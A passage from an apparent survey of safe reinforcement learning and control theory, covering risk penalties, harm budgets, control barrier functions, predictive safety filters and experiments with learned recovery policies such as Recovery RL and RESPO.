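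Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a finite threshold above which a penalty gives the same policies as this rule. The threshold is 160 in the example, but it rises to 8,000 if the risk on the fast route falls from 5% to 0.1%. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, D, although they found it easy to guess. Setting D to 500 gave the same policy as an infinite penalty in all 21 of their benchmark problems, and the computation was at least ten times faster. If D is too low, it can hide large differences in risk. With D = 4, for example, an action that costs 1 and fails half the time has the same expected cost as one that costs 3 and never fails.

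The rule also doesn't specify how to count the costs of failed attempts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two conventions. The one that Kolobov and colleagues use counts only the attempts that reach the goal. The other also counts failed attempts, up to the moment when the goal becomes unreachable. Suppose two recoveries both succeed 95% of the time. The first costs 2 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails, and the second costs 3 either way. If only successes count, the averages are 2 and 3, so the first is chosen. If failures count too, the averages are 4.4 and 3, so the second is chosen. Counting failures makes more sense for recovery after harm, because failed attempts can hurt people too. But this convention stops counting once the goal is unreachable, so it would leave out years of attack traffic from a computer that nobody can clean.

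*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* argues that maximising the chance of return can be too cautious. A designer also cannot tell from the size of a finite penalty how often the agent will fail. The paper instead caps the probability of failure at ε and looks for the lowest-cost policy within that cap. With a cap of 5%, the agent in the example takes the fast route. With a cap of 4%, it takes the fast route with 80% probability and the certain route otherwise, which gives a 4% risk and an average cost of 3.6. Choosing at random is reasonable for a company with thousands of computers, but the owner of a single computer may find it strange that its risk, either 5% or none, is picked at random.

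| Rule | Route the agent takes in the example |
|---|---|
| Finite penalty D | Fast if D is below 160, certain if it is above |
| Highest chance of return first, then lowest cost | Certain |
| At most a 5% chance of failure | Fast |
| At most a 4% chance of failure | Fast 80% of the time, certain 20% |

Computing the best policy under a cap is difficult, so the paper replaces the true probability of failure with a discounted estimate. The estimate is never below the true value, so any policy whose estimate is within the cap does meet the cap. But the estimate counts time spent away from the goal as partial failure. With γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to succeed after ten steps gets an estimated failure probability of 9.6%, and a cap of 5% would exclude it. With γ = 0.999, the estimate falls to about 1%.

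### Harm budgets and the price of harm

A cap limits how often recovery fails, whereas the constrained decision process described earlier limits the expected total cost to a budget C. The right budget is hard to find. For the pinned hand at γ = 0.9, no policy can meet a budget of 10, because even an immediate release has a total cost of 12.2. A budget of 60 allows the robot to hold on forever. The constraint permits any expected cost up to C, so with a budget of 30 the robot can press for seven steps before it turns its wrist, and it will do so if its task rewards the delay.

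A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, turns the budget into a price. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − C)

and the training algorithm raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. Take two ways of cleaning the hijacked computer, with invented figures. A quick clean-up saves 10 hours of the owner's work and allows 1 more minute of attack traffic. A careful one saves 16 hours and allows 4 more minutes. The careful clean-up is better when λ is below 2 hours of work per minute of traffic, and the quick one is better when λ is above 2.

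Suppose the budget is an average of 2 minutes of attack traffic. The best policy uses the careful clean-up in a third of cases and saves 12 hours of work on average. If the budget rises to 3 minutes, it uses the careful clean-up in two thirds of cases and saves 14 hours. Each extra minute therefore saves 2 more hours, so λ is 2 hours per minute. An owner who chose the 2-minute budget has accepted that trade-off, perhaps without knowing it. A designer who instead sets λ directly, as a penalty for each minute, can't tell from the penalty how much harm the agent will do. *FAITH* notes that a low fixed penalty permits violations and a high one makes the agent too cautious, while adjusting the penalty during training can be unstable.

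Yu and colleagues give each state its own multiplier on the penalty for violating a constraint, which requires the worst future violation to be zero or less. Outside the feasible set, no policy can satisfy this constraint, so the multiplier rises without limit. As it goes to infinity, reward stops mattering and the agent takes the safest action available. In practice, Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier to keep training stable, so an agent outside the feasible set may still give up a little safety for reward.

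*FAITH* bounds the extra harm that a similar compromise can allow. Its safety filter weighs the predicted peak harm, multiplied by λ, against how much it changes the task policy's proposed action. When no action is safe, an ideal filter chooses one whose predicted peak harm exceeds the minimum by at most d²/λ, where d is the largest distance between any two actions. If d is 2 and λ is 100, the excess is at most 0.04. The bound doesn't account for errors in the prediction.

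### Strict priority

Some designers do not want an agent to trade safety for reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a strict order of priority in which the agent compares rewards only between options that are equally safe. Such an order is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. One example is the rule that puts the chance of return before its cost.

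They express the priority as an axiom called Safety First. Any option with some chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every option with no such chance. No single-number reward can represent this preference. To see why, suppose that a computer's owner would rather have it back by five o'clock than by six, and would accept either rather than lose it. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes that some gamble between getting it back at five and losing it is as good as getting it back at six for certain. Under Safety First no such gamble exists, because any chance of losing the computer makes the gamble worse than getting it back at six, and removing that chance leaves the owner certain to get it back at five, which is better. The agent therefore needs two numbers, and must compare options first by the probability of safety and then by expected reward.

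This is consistent with the result of Kolobov and colleagues that a large enough penalty gives the same policies as strict priority, because the threshold for a large enough penalty depends on the problem. In the example with two routes, the threshold is 8/p, where p is the risk on the fast route, so with any fixed penalty the agent will accept a small enough risk.

Strict priority is easier to defend when the probabilities are exact. If a neural network estimates the chance of return as 0.9500 for one plan and 0.9499 for another, the agent must choose the first, even if it destroys a year of the owner's work and the second destroys nothing. The difference may be only estimation error. Such estimates almost never tie exactly, so cost would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows each objective some slack, so the agent could use cost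 to choose between plans that are about equally safe. The designer then has to choose the amount of slack, and within that margin the agent can again trade safety for lower cost.

### Scoring the whole recovery

Li and colleagues require the trajectory τ to end in the safe set and, subject to that, have the agent maximise the expected value of R(τ), a score based on people's preferences. R could be the negative of peak harm or total harm, but it can also reflect things that a running count of violations leaves out, such as whether the agent asked the owner before it wiped the disk. Li and colleagues want R to reward efficient recoveries that repair the harm thoroughly, cause no new harm and prevent a recurrence.

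The constraint prevents the agent from giving up a safe ending for a higher score under R. Suppose one plan preserves every file and keeps the owner well informed but leaves the malware running, and R gives it a score of 9. Restoring a backup scores 6 and wiping the disk scores 5. The agent restores the backup, because the first plan ends in a harmful state and the backup has the higher score of the two that remain.

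The constraint applies only to the final state. If R favours it, the agent can let the attack run for another hour to save a week of the owner's work. It can even cause a new harm on the way, as long as it repairs that harm by the end. Only R can limit the harm done during recovery, and R depends on the choices of the people who shaped it. If those people think mainly of the computer's owner, R may give very little weight to the strangers under attack.

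If each action has a single outcome, the best policy follows the highest-scoring trajectory that ends safely. If outcomes are uncertain, requiring a guaranteed safe ending would rule out a plan with a 5% risk of ending unsafely, whatever its score, and might rule out every plan. The designer would then need to cap the risk instead, or maximise the chance of a safe ending first and R second.

Averaging R over uncertain outcomes also assumes that people judge gambles by their average score. Suppose one recovery has a certain score of 2, while another has equal chances of scoring 5 or 0. The second has the higher average, at 2.5. But scores fitted to people's choices between plans don't necessarily show which gambles they would accept, and a cautious owner might well prefer the certain 2.

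As the example of the published database showed, the objective gives no guidance when the agent cannot reach any safe state, unless the designer relaxes the standard of safety. To keep a fixed standard, a designer could rank policies first by their chance of ending safely and then by R. If every policy had zero chance of ending safely, R alone would decide the ranking, and the agent could still prefer warning the victims to doing nothing. Kolobov and colleagues' version of this rule would not produce that preference, because it assigns a cost of zero to every policy that cannot reach the goal and so ranks them all equally.

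Minimising total harm does work at a dead end. Suppose an agent cannot remove the malware but can cut its attack traffic from 5 units per step to 1, starting with the next step. At γ = 0.9, the cut lowers the discounted total harm from 50 to 14, so the agent makes it even though the computer will never be safe again.

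## Theory: guarantees of return when the system's dynamics are known

The proof that minimising total harm brings an agent back to safety applies to the optimal policy, which training may never find. Control theory also offers a guarantee, which a controller can enforce one action at a time. If engineers have equations for how actions change the state, the controller can check each action before it is taken and allow only those that bring the state closer to safety at a set rate.

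### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* gives each state a number b that is positive inside a chosen set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still, and it can set its own speed directly. Then b can be the distance in metres minus 1. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state of the region under study, some available action satisfies

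rate of change of b ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when b is zero. With the simple choice α(b) = b per second, a robot 3 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre the robot must stop. If the person steps forward and the gap shrinks to half a metre, b is −0.5 and the right-hand side becomes +0.5, so the robot must back away at 0.5 metres per second or faster. The inequality that slowed its approach also makes it retreat.

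Earlier conditions did not combine these effects as well. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which requires only that b not decrease at the boundary, so it does not constrain a robot that is already too close. Some later methods required that b never decrease anywhere, which keeps people safe but prevents a robot 3 metres away from ever coming closer.

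The task policy proposes an action, and the controller substitutes the closest action that satisfies the inequality. Noise or an error in the equations may still let the robot cross the boundary, and the controller then drives it back. If the error persists, the robot does not return all the way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under a bounded disturbance the state returns to an enlarged version of the safe set, which grows with the bound. If an undetected fault pushes the robot towards the person at up to 0.1 metres per second, the robot may settle 10 centimetres too close.

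The guarantee of return also covers only states in which some action satisfies the inequality. For the car heading for a wall, b can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, v²/16. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate and b stays constant, so a car in the feasible set can stay there. But at 10 metres from the wall and 30 metres per second, b is −46 and must rise to satisfy the inequality, and braking cannot raise it. Barrier functions are also generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the states that could be kept safe, according to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

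### A minimum fall at every step

Learning agents usually act in separate steps, so they need a stepwise version of the inequality. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a *safety index*, which has the opposite sign to b: it is high in dangerous states and zero or negative in safe ones. If z(s) is the index of state s, the next state s′ must satisfy

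z(s′) < max{z(s) − η, 0}

where η is a positive number. From an index of 1 with η = 0.1, the index is below 0.9 after one step, below 0.8 after two and below 0 after ten, so the return takes at most 10 steps. After that, the condition keeps the index below zero.

The index can be positive before any harm occurs, because Ma and colleagues base it on speed of approach as well as distance. With one choice of their parameters, a car 3.1 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 6 metres per second has an index of 1, although it has broken no constraint. The same rule can therefore override the agent's action to prevent a violation, or bring the agent back after one.

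If no available action lowers the index by the required amount, the set of permitted actions is empty, so the condition cannot guide the agent's choice and the ten-step limit no longer holds. Ma and colleagues assume that this never happens in any starting state, and choose the parameters of the index accordingly. Sometimes a smaller η solves the problem. If the best action lowers the index by only 0.05, a designer can set η to 0.04 and accept a limit of 25 steps.

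A smaller η does not help the robot arm that has pinned someone's hand, because the excess force must rise from 5 to 8 newtons before the hand comes free. If the index is the excess force, no action lowers it, and the condition forbids the only way to free the hand. An index that is 2 while the hand is pinned, 1 during the turn and 0 afterwards would work. But to write that index, the designer must already know how to free the hand.

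The guarantee also assumes that each action has a single outcome and that the agent can predict the action's effect on the index. Ma and colleagues' agent has no equations for this effect and learns it from experience, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are.

### Planning a few steps ahead

An agent that plans several steps ahead can find a way back to safety that first makes things worse. A *predictive safety filter* uses such plans to check the task policy's actions. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a basic version. At each step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the task policy proposes. Every action must stay within the machine's physical limits, and every predicted state must satisfy the safety constraints. The last state must lie in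 a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be the set of states in which it is stationary. The filter carries out the first action and then plans again.

If the model is exact, a filter that has found one plan can always find another by dropping the action it has just taken and adding one at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set. The filter can find plans only from states in the feasible set, and if its plans are short, it may find them from only a small part of that set. For example, a car at 30 metres per second needs 3.75 seconds to stop, so a filter that must bring it to a standstill within 2 seconds has no solution, even on an empty road.

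A large disturbance can also leave the filter without a solution. Every plan starts from the present state, so if the arm is already pressing 5 newtons over its limit, every plan breaks a constraint immediately. The filter then supplies no action when the person most needs one. Some versions allow for disturbances of a known size or probability, but they fail in the same way when a disturbance exceeds what their designers expected. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) finds a similar problem in filters that only keep the state inside a precomputed set, and adds a condition that brings the state back.

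### Why softer constraints are not enough

Engineers often handle the lack of a solution by softening the constraints. A constraint that requires c(x) ≤ 0 becomes c(x) ≤ ξ, where the *slack* ξ is the violation allowed at that step. The filter first finds the smallest total slack any plan needs. It then chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal without exceeding the slack it found for each step. For the pinned hand and a ten-step plan, holding still needs 5 newtons of slack at every step, or 50 in total, and leaves the hand trapped at the end. Turning the wrist needs only 5 + 8 = 13 in total, so the filter chooses that and the arm releases the hand.

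But the filter can also put off a recovery forever. Suppose the arm has closed around the hand and presses well within its limit, but to let go it must turn its wrist, which exceeds the limit by 8 newtons for one step. Suppose too that a plan that never lets go needs more than 8 newtons of slack, because it misses the terminal set. Turning the wrist needs 8 newtons of slack whether the arm does it at the next step or five steps from now, so the filter can keep choosing a plan that turns the wrist later and never actually turn it.

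Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this by tightening the constraints along the plan. A state i steps ahead must satisfy c(x) ≤ −Δᵢ, where Δᵢ starts at zero and grows with i. If Δᵢ = 0.01i, turning the wrist at the next step needs 8.01 newtons of slack and turning it in five steps needs 8.05. Because waiting requires more slack, the arm turns at once. The total slack is 8.01 before the turn, 8 during it and 0 afterwards. It falls at every step even though the force rises first, so it works as the safety index that the designer could not easily write by hand.

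Some recoveries take longer than the plan. If the release took ten steps at 8 newtons over the limit, starting from an excess of 5, a ten-step plan would need 77 newtons of slack and still end with the hand trapped. Holding still would need only 50. The full method therefore solves an auxiliary problem that also penalises the distance from the terminal set at the end of the plan:

h_PB(x) = min over plans of [ α_f × terminal slack + sum of slacks at earlier steps ]

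The terminal slack comes from a barrier function that the designer constructs in advance. In a region around the terminal set, some action must always be able to reduce this function. A plan that brings the arm closer to releasing the hand therefore ends with less terminal slack, and a large enough weight α_f makes the auxiliary problem favor that plan despite the extra force. After solving the auxiliary problem, the filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that stays within the slacks it found.

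### Why the state must return

The proof compares each plan with the one before it. After taking the first action, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action at the end. If the old plan ended outside the terminal set, the extra action reduces the terminal slack, and α_f is large enough that this reduction outweighs any violation the extra step adds.

If the old plan ended inside the terminal set, the slack was at an earlier step. Any slack at the step just taken drops out of the sum, and any slack at a later step shrinks because that step is now one place nearer in the plan, where the constraint is slightly looser. In every case the reused plan has a lower total, and the best new plan's total is at least as low. The value of h_PB therefore falls at every step until it reaches zero.

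A number that always falls might still level off above zero, as the sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 does. Wabersich and Zeilinger rule this out by showing that, on a closed and bounded region, the size of the fall has a positive lower bound that varies continuously with the state. At or beyond any given distance from the target set, the fall is therefore at least some fixed positive amount, so the state must eventually come closer than that distance. This gives *asymptotic stability*, which means that a state that starts near the target set stays near it, and a state that starts anywhere in the region converges to it.

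The target set contains the states where h_PB is zero. The tightening makes this set slightly smaller than the set from which the original filter could find a plan. The guarantee covers starting states where h_PB is below a limit that rises with α_f, so a larger weight lets the method recover from larger violations.

### Simulated tests and computing time

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested recovery in two simulations. One was an unstable system with two state variables, which planned 20 steps ahead. The other was a car with a target speed of 5 metres per second, which had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line and within 45 degrees of its direction. The car planned 2.5 seconds ahead in 50 steps. They started both systems at the edge of the region the guarantee covers, and every trajectory they show returned to the target set. These results agree with the theorem but give little evidence about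 what happens when the model is wrong.

The method has to solve two planning problems at every step, which takes time. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, trained a neural network in advance to estimate h_PB. The filter then searches only one step ahead for an action that lowers the estimate. On a simulated pendulum with ten-step plans, the average computing time per step fell from 21 to 11 milliseconds.

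The saving was larger for a simulated miniature race car among nine obstacles. The original method took 500 milliseconds per step on average. The new one took 37 milliseconds when it overrode the proposed action and 0.26 milliseconds when it approved it. But the car's model advances in steps of 20 milliseconds, so on the same hardware an override would still come 17 milliseconds late. Generating about 12 million training examples also took 20 hours on 48 processor cores.

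The pendulum experiment compared the method of Wabersich and Zeilinger with an ordinary soft-constrained filter. The pendulum started at 5 radians per second, well above its limit of 1.5. With a high penalty on slack, the soft-constrained filter behaved just like their method, but with low penalties it failed to bring the pendulum back within its limits. Their method also needs a large enough weight, α_f, but the proof gives a sufficient value.

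Errors in the network weaken the guarantee. If its estimate is off by at most ε, the guaranteed fall at each step shrinks by up to 4ε. Near the safe set, where the fall is small, this can cancel it. Didier and Zeilinger therefore prove only that the state returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and this neighbourhood widens with the network's error and the size of any disturbance. When they deliberately used a network too small to fit the data, its corrections inside the safe set totalled about nine times those of the exact method. Training it on negative values inside the set, instead of zeros, reduced this to 3.5 times.

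### Eventual return and return by a deadline

An asymptotic guarantee sets no deadline for returning to safety. If the robot that is half a metre too close retreats at the minimum rate, it is still 18 centimetres too close after one second, 2.5 centimetres after three and 3 millimetres after five, and it never quite reaches the boundary. A designer can avoid this by setting the target distance to 1.1 metres, so that the robot passes the 1-metre mark after about 1.8 seconds.

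Another option is to change the inequality so that it forces arrival in finite time. Outside the safe set, the version in *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires b to rise at a rate of at least k|b|^ρ, where k > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1. With k = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the robot reaches the boundary within 1.41 seconds. With ρ = 0, the minimum rate is constant, as in Ma and colleagues' stepwise condition, and the robot arrives within 0.5 seconds.

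*Prescribed Time Higher Order Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deadline, and *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) adds a fourth.

| Kind of return | What the guarantee promises |
|---|---|
| Asymptotic | The state comes as close to the safe set as one likes, but may never enter it |
| Finite-time | The state arrives within a time that depends on where it starts |
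| Fixed-time | The state arrives within the same time limit from every starting state |
| Prescribed-time | The state arrives within a time that the user sets |
| Exact-time | The state arrives at a moment that the user sets |

Faster return has drawbacks. Finite-time methods may cause *chattering* near the boundary, where the controller switches rapidly between actions. A machine's physical limits may also make a deadline impossible to meet. If the robot can back away at no more than 0.3 metres per second, it needs at least 1.7 seconds to cover half a metre, whatever deadline the inequality sets. *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a finite-time return is possible within such limits, and demonstrates the method on two-dimensional obstacle avoidance.

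### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees need a model that predicts the next state correctly or with bounded error. They also need a safe set written as inequalities, and a controller that can measure the quantities in those inequalities. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) relaxes the last requirement by adapting barrier functions to uncertainty about the current state.

Other recent methods replace the known equations with learned ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the agent to policies that stay safe and within the region where the learned model is sufficiently certain. This restriction makes sense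 for preventing harm, but an agent that has just caused harm may be in a state it has never visited, where its model is least reliable.

*SAFTER* (2026) requires a backup trajectory that reaches a recovery set by the end of the plan. Its guarantee applies to the model used for safety, and the method checks the backup trajectory only at sampled moments, so a violation could occur between them. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues list among the remaining challenges combining reachability analysis with barrier functions, which can help a system return after a violation.

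A desktop computer meets few of these assumptions, so researchers have to judge safety filters for language-model agents mainly by experiment. Files, processes and permissions change abruptly, so a rate of change has no clear meaning for them. The stepwise condition, however, does not need smooth change. An agent could use a checklist as its index, with one point each for attack traffic, malware on the disk and a stolen password that still works, and require every step to remove a point.

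The agent would need an action certain to remove a piece of malware. In the earlier example of the hijacked computer, any clean-up attempt could fail, so no action met this condition. Repeated attempts still had an 86% chance of success. An attacker is not a disturbance of bounded size either, since a single command can lock the agent out. Malware that hides itself would also lower the index while remaining on the disk.

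Restoring a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a trusted snapshot comes closer to meeting the assumptions, because the action has one well-understood outcome and ends in a known state. However, the guarantee would cover only the machine, not the emails that the malware had already sent.

A conversation fits the theory even less well. Suppose a chatbot has told someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The relevant state includes what the person believes and whether they have taken the dose, and the chatbot can observe neither directly. Nobody has an equation for how a correction will change the person's mind. The chatbot also has no terminal set in which it can keep the person safe, because they may close the chat and follow the first answer.

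## Experiments with learned recovery policies on simulated and physical robots

When nobody has equations for a system, an agent can learn from experience which actions lead to harm and how to return to safety. *Leave No Trace* (2018), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a reset policy alongside the task policy to bring the agent back to where it started. According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, training the two together ensures that the task policy learns only what the reset policy can undo. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an explorer must be able to return to its starting point, but here the robot learns how to return instead of computing it.

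Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. For example, a robot reaching into a fridge and about to knock over a milk carton only has to move its hand away from the carton, without leaving the fridge and returning to its starting position. Their method, *Recovery RL*, therefore aims for a nearby safe state.

A 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues listed learning without any resets as an open problem for future research. Without resets, an agent gets only one attempt, so it has to stay safe while it is still learning which behavior is safe.

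### The tasks and the override

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested *Recovery RL* on six simulated tasks and a physical robot. In three of the simulations, the agent moves a point through a flat space with obstacles or walls and observes only the point's position. In a fourth, it navigates a maze using camera images. In the other two, a gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without tipping any of them by 15 degrees or more. In one of these, the gripper must also avoid touching a second arm that swings through the workspace.

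The physical robot was the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Guided by a small image from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. In all of these tasks the episode ended at the first violation, so the experiments test overriding the agent's actions to prevent harm, not recovery afterwards.

The safety critic scores a state together with a proposed action, so the override can block a bad action while the agent is still safe. A critic that scored only states could not detect the danger until the agent reached a dangerous state. The algorithm trains the critic by reducing the squared difference between the critic's estimate for each recorded step and the value that the recursion gives from the next state. It trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate, so that errors tend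 to be on the cautious side.

The data come from the combined policy, including its overrides. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues' objection that the critic measures the risk of an untrained task policy. However, that policy still chooses every action that the critic scores below the threshold.

The critic discounts future violations, so the discount factor γ and the threshold together determine how early the override can react. A violation certain to happen in k steps triggers the override only if γᵏ exceeds the threshold. The last column below is calculated from the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues used.

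| Task | Discount factor γ | Threshold | Furthest ahead that a certain violation triggers the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Second navigation task | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Lifting the red block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Lifting the red block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
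| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

In the maze, an agent certain to hit a wall gets no correction until two steps before the collision. The block-lifting settings allow an action with a 40% chance of toppling a block at the next step and no risk after that, because it scores only 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far gave so many states high scores that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

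Once the override is active, the recovery policy looks for actions with a low risk score. It has two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to output the lowest-scoring action directly. The model-based version also learns to predict how actions change the state. It searches for a plan of 5 to 15 steps with the lowest total score and replans as the state changes.

### Why the task policy needs false records

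The override can prevent the task policy from learning about the actions it proposes. Suppose it proposes pushing the gripper right, into the neighbouring blocks, and the recovery policy moves the gripper left instead. If the training record contains the action the robot carried out, the task policy learns what happens when the gripper moves left, but nothing about its own proposal. It may then keep proposing to move right and never make progress.

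Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the data, storing the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, as if pushing right had moved the gripper left. The task policy is then trained as though dangerous actions had safe outcomes that usually do little for the task, which encourages it to try other actions. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely managed to lift the red block.

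From the relabelled records, the task policy has learned that pushing right is unproductive, but not that it topples blocks. The robot may therefore be safe only while the override catches the policy's unsafe proposals, which matters if an engineer later removes the override to save computing time.

### Violations before the count begins

Before the agent starts learning its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations. In the navigation tasks and on the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the violations by starting the agent in random places and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements when it came close.

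The recordings for the basic block task contained 363 violations in 20,000 transitions. Those for the camera maze had 3,466 in 20,000, and those for the surgical robot had 649 in 6,000. The low violation counts reported for *Recovery RL* exclude these deliberate violations, because counting begins when the agent starts on its task. Causing violations deliberately is reasonable when the obstacle is a piece of printed plastic and someone controls the collision. For a robot that works near people, the designer would need to get the examples another way, such as by using a simulator or dummies.

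In the block task, the method did much worse without pretraining on these examples. Performance fell far less when the researchers kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The agent therefore learned most of what it knew about danger in this task from the recordings.

The method did not need many examples of violations. Performance stayed good with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and fell sharply only below that. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18. This is encouraging for settings where examples are hard to collect, but the task has only one main way to go wrong, and a household robot would need examples of many more kinds of failure.

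### Successes traded against violations

In simulation, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared *Recovery RL* with five earlier methods and with an agent that ignored the constraints, training each 10 times with different random seeds. One of the earlier methods subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward after a violation. The other four use the same pretrained critic as *Recovery RL*, but train a single policy both to pursue the task and to keep the estimated risk low. One of these four is the closest comparison because it also rejects risky actions, drawing new ones from the same policy until one falls below the risk threshold.

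Each method's score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. *Recovery RL* scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation. The earlier methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations. In the basic block task, the model-based version of *Recovery RL* succeeded most often and violated the constraint least.

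The model-free version did much worse in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning with a learned model compensates for errors in the critic. A policy that simply picks the action with the lowest score at the current step can choose badly because of a single wrong score. Planning adds up many scores, so one error has less effect.

A ratio also hides the amount of harm. A robot with 1,000 successes and 99 violations scores 10.0, and one with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, but the first leaves much more damage for someone to repair. In the separate counts, *Recovery RL* was generally among the safest methods, and where another method was safer, that method succeeded less often. In the block task with the moving arm, *Recovery RL* had fewer successes than the next best method.

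The earlier methods were also harder to tune, because their results in the basic block task depended heavily on the size of the penalty for risk. *Recovery RL* kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds as long as the discount factor for risk stayed fixed. This helps engineers because finding the right penalty by trial and error causes violations.

On the surgical robot, *Recovery RL* traded successes against violations about 3 times more efficiently than the next best method. The evidence is more limited here because each method had only three runs, and *Recovery RL* was compared with only the unconstrained agent and one of the five safe methods. In a second test on the same robot, the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. *Recovery RL* again had more successes and fewer violations than the two alternatives.

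### What the agent was doing when it failed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation happened. The table gives the percentage of violations that happened while it was in control.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting the red block | 95% | 98% |
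| Lifting the red block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, then, the critic had usually detected the danger and the recovery policy had failed to avert it. The recovery policy may have chosen bad actions, or it may have taken over too late, in a state outside the feasible set, where no policy could have helped. The percentages do not distinguish these cases, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy. Warning times in the maze were short, so late warnings are a plausible explanation there.

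They find the pattern encouraging because an agent that detects danger but cannot escape could call a human supervisor. The supervisor would need enough time to act, though, and two steps of a control loop are unlikely to be enough.

The surgical robot showed the reverse pattern. The recovery policy was not active at any of the violations, so the critic had given no warning and a supervisor would not have been called. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck. This was also the only one of these tasks with real cameras and imprecise cables, which suggests that detecting danger may be harder outside a simulator than the simulated results imply. However, the evidence is limited to three runs on one robot.

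### Letting the agent carry on

Ganai and colleagues (2023) tested RESPO, the method that minimises total harm outside the feasible set, in simulators. Violations add up over an episode, so an agent that leaves the safe set can limit the total by returning. In the six main tasks, a car had to reach a goal among hazards, a small robot had to press buttons in order while avoiding moving objects, and a ball had to run under a speed limit. A drone had to circle inside a safety zone, a two-legged runner had to stay out of a forbidden area behind it, and a robot arm had to reach a point while avoiding an unsafe region. They trained each method five times per task, for 9 million steps each time.

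RESPO had no violations with the two-legged runner and earned the highest reward of the safety methods. In the ball and drone tasks, it ended with almost no violations. In the button task, the method of Yu and colleagues, which minimises peak harm, earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. In the arm task, only one method had fewer violations than RESPO.

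RESPO's performance depends heavily on which measure of harm it minimises. A variant that kept the learned estimate of φ, the chance of future harm, but minimised peak harm instead of total harm always had very high violations. Ganai and colleagues attribute this partly to having no guarantee that the agent will return to safety and partly to the weak training signal from peak harm, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

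The experiments also included a standard method with a harm budget of zero. It kept violations low but earned almost no reward, because the penalty for harm rose so quickly in training that the reward stopped mattering.

Ganai and colleagues' theory requires the estimate of φ to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the Lagrange multiplier. When they made the estimate learn ten times faster or slower than intended, the reward fell by about half and violations generally stayed the same. A hundredfold change brought the reward close to zero. The errors in these tests made the agent too cautious, which is the safer way to fail, but an engineer who checked only the violation counts would miss the problem.

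Total violations measure recovery only indirectly. A count of 20 could mean twenty lapses, each corrected at once, or a single lapse that lasted twenty steps, and the robot's owner might care a great deal which it was.

A smaller experiment tests the return to safety. Its system behaves like a cart on a track. The cart must stay within 5 units of the centre and below a speed of 5, and it can change its speed by at most 0.5 per second. It starts inside the safe set but outside the feasible set, so it is bound to break a limit.

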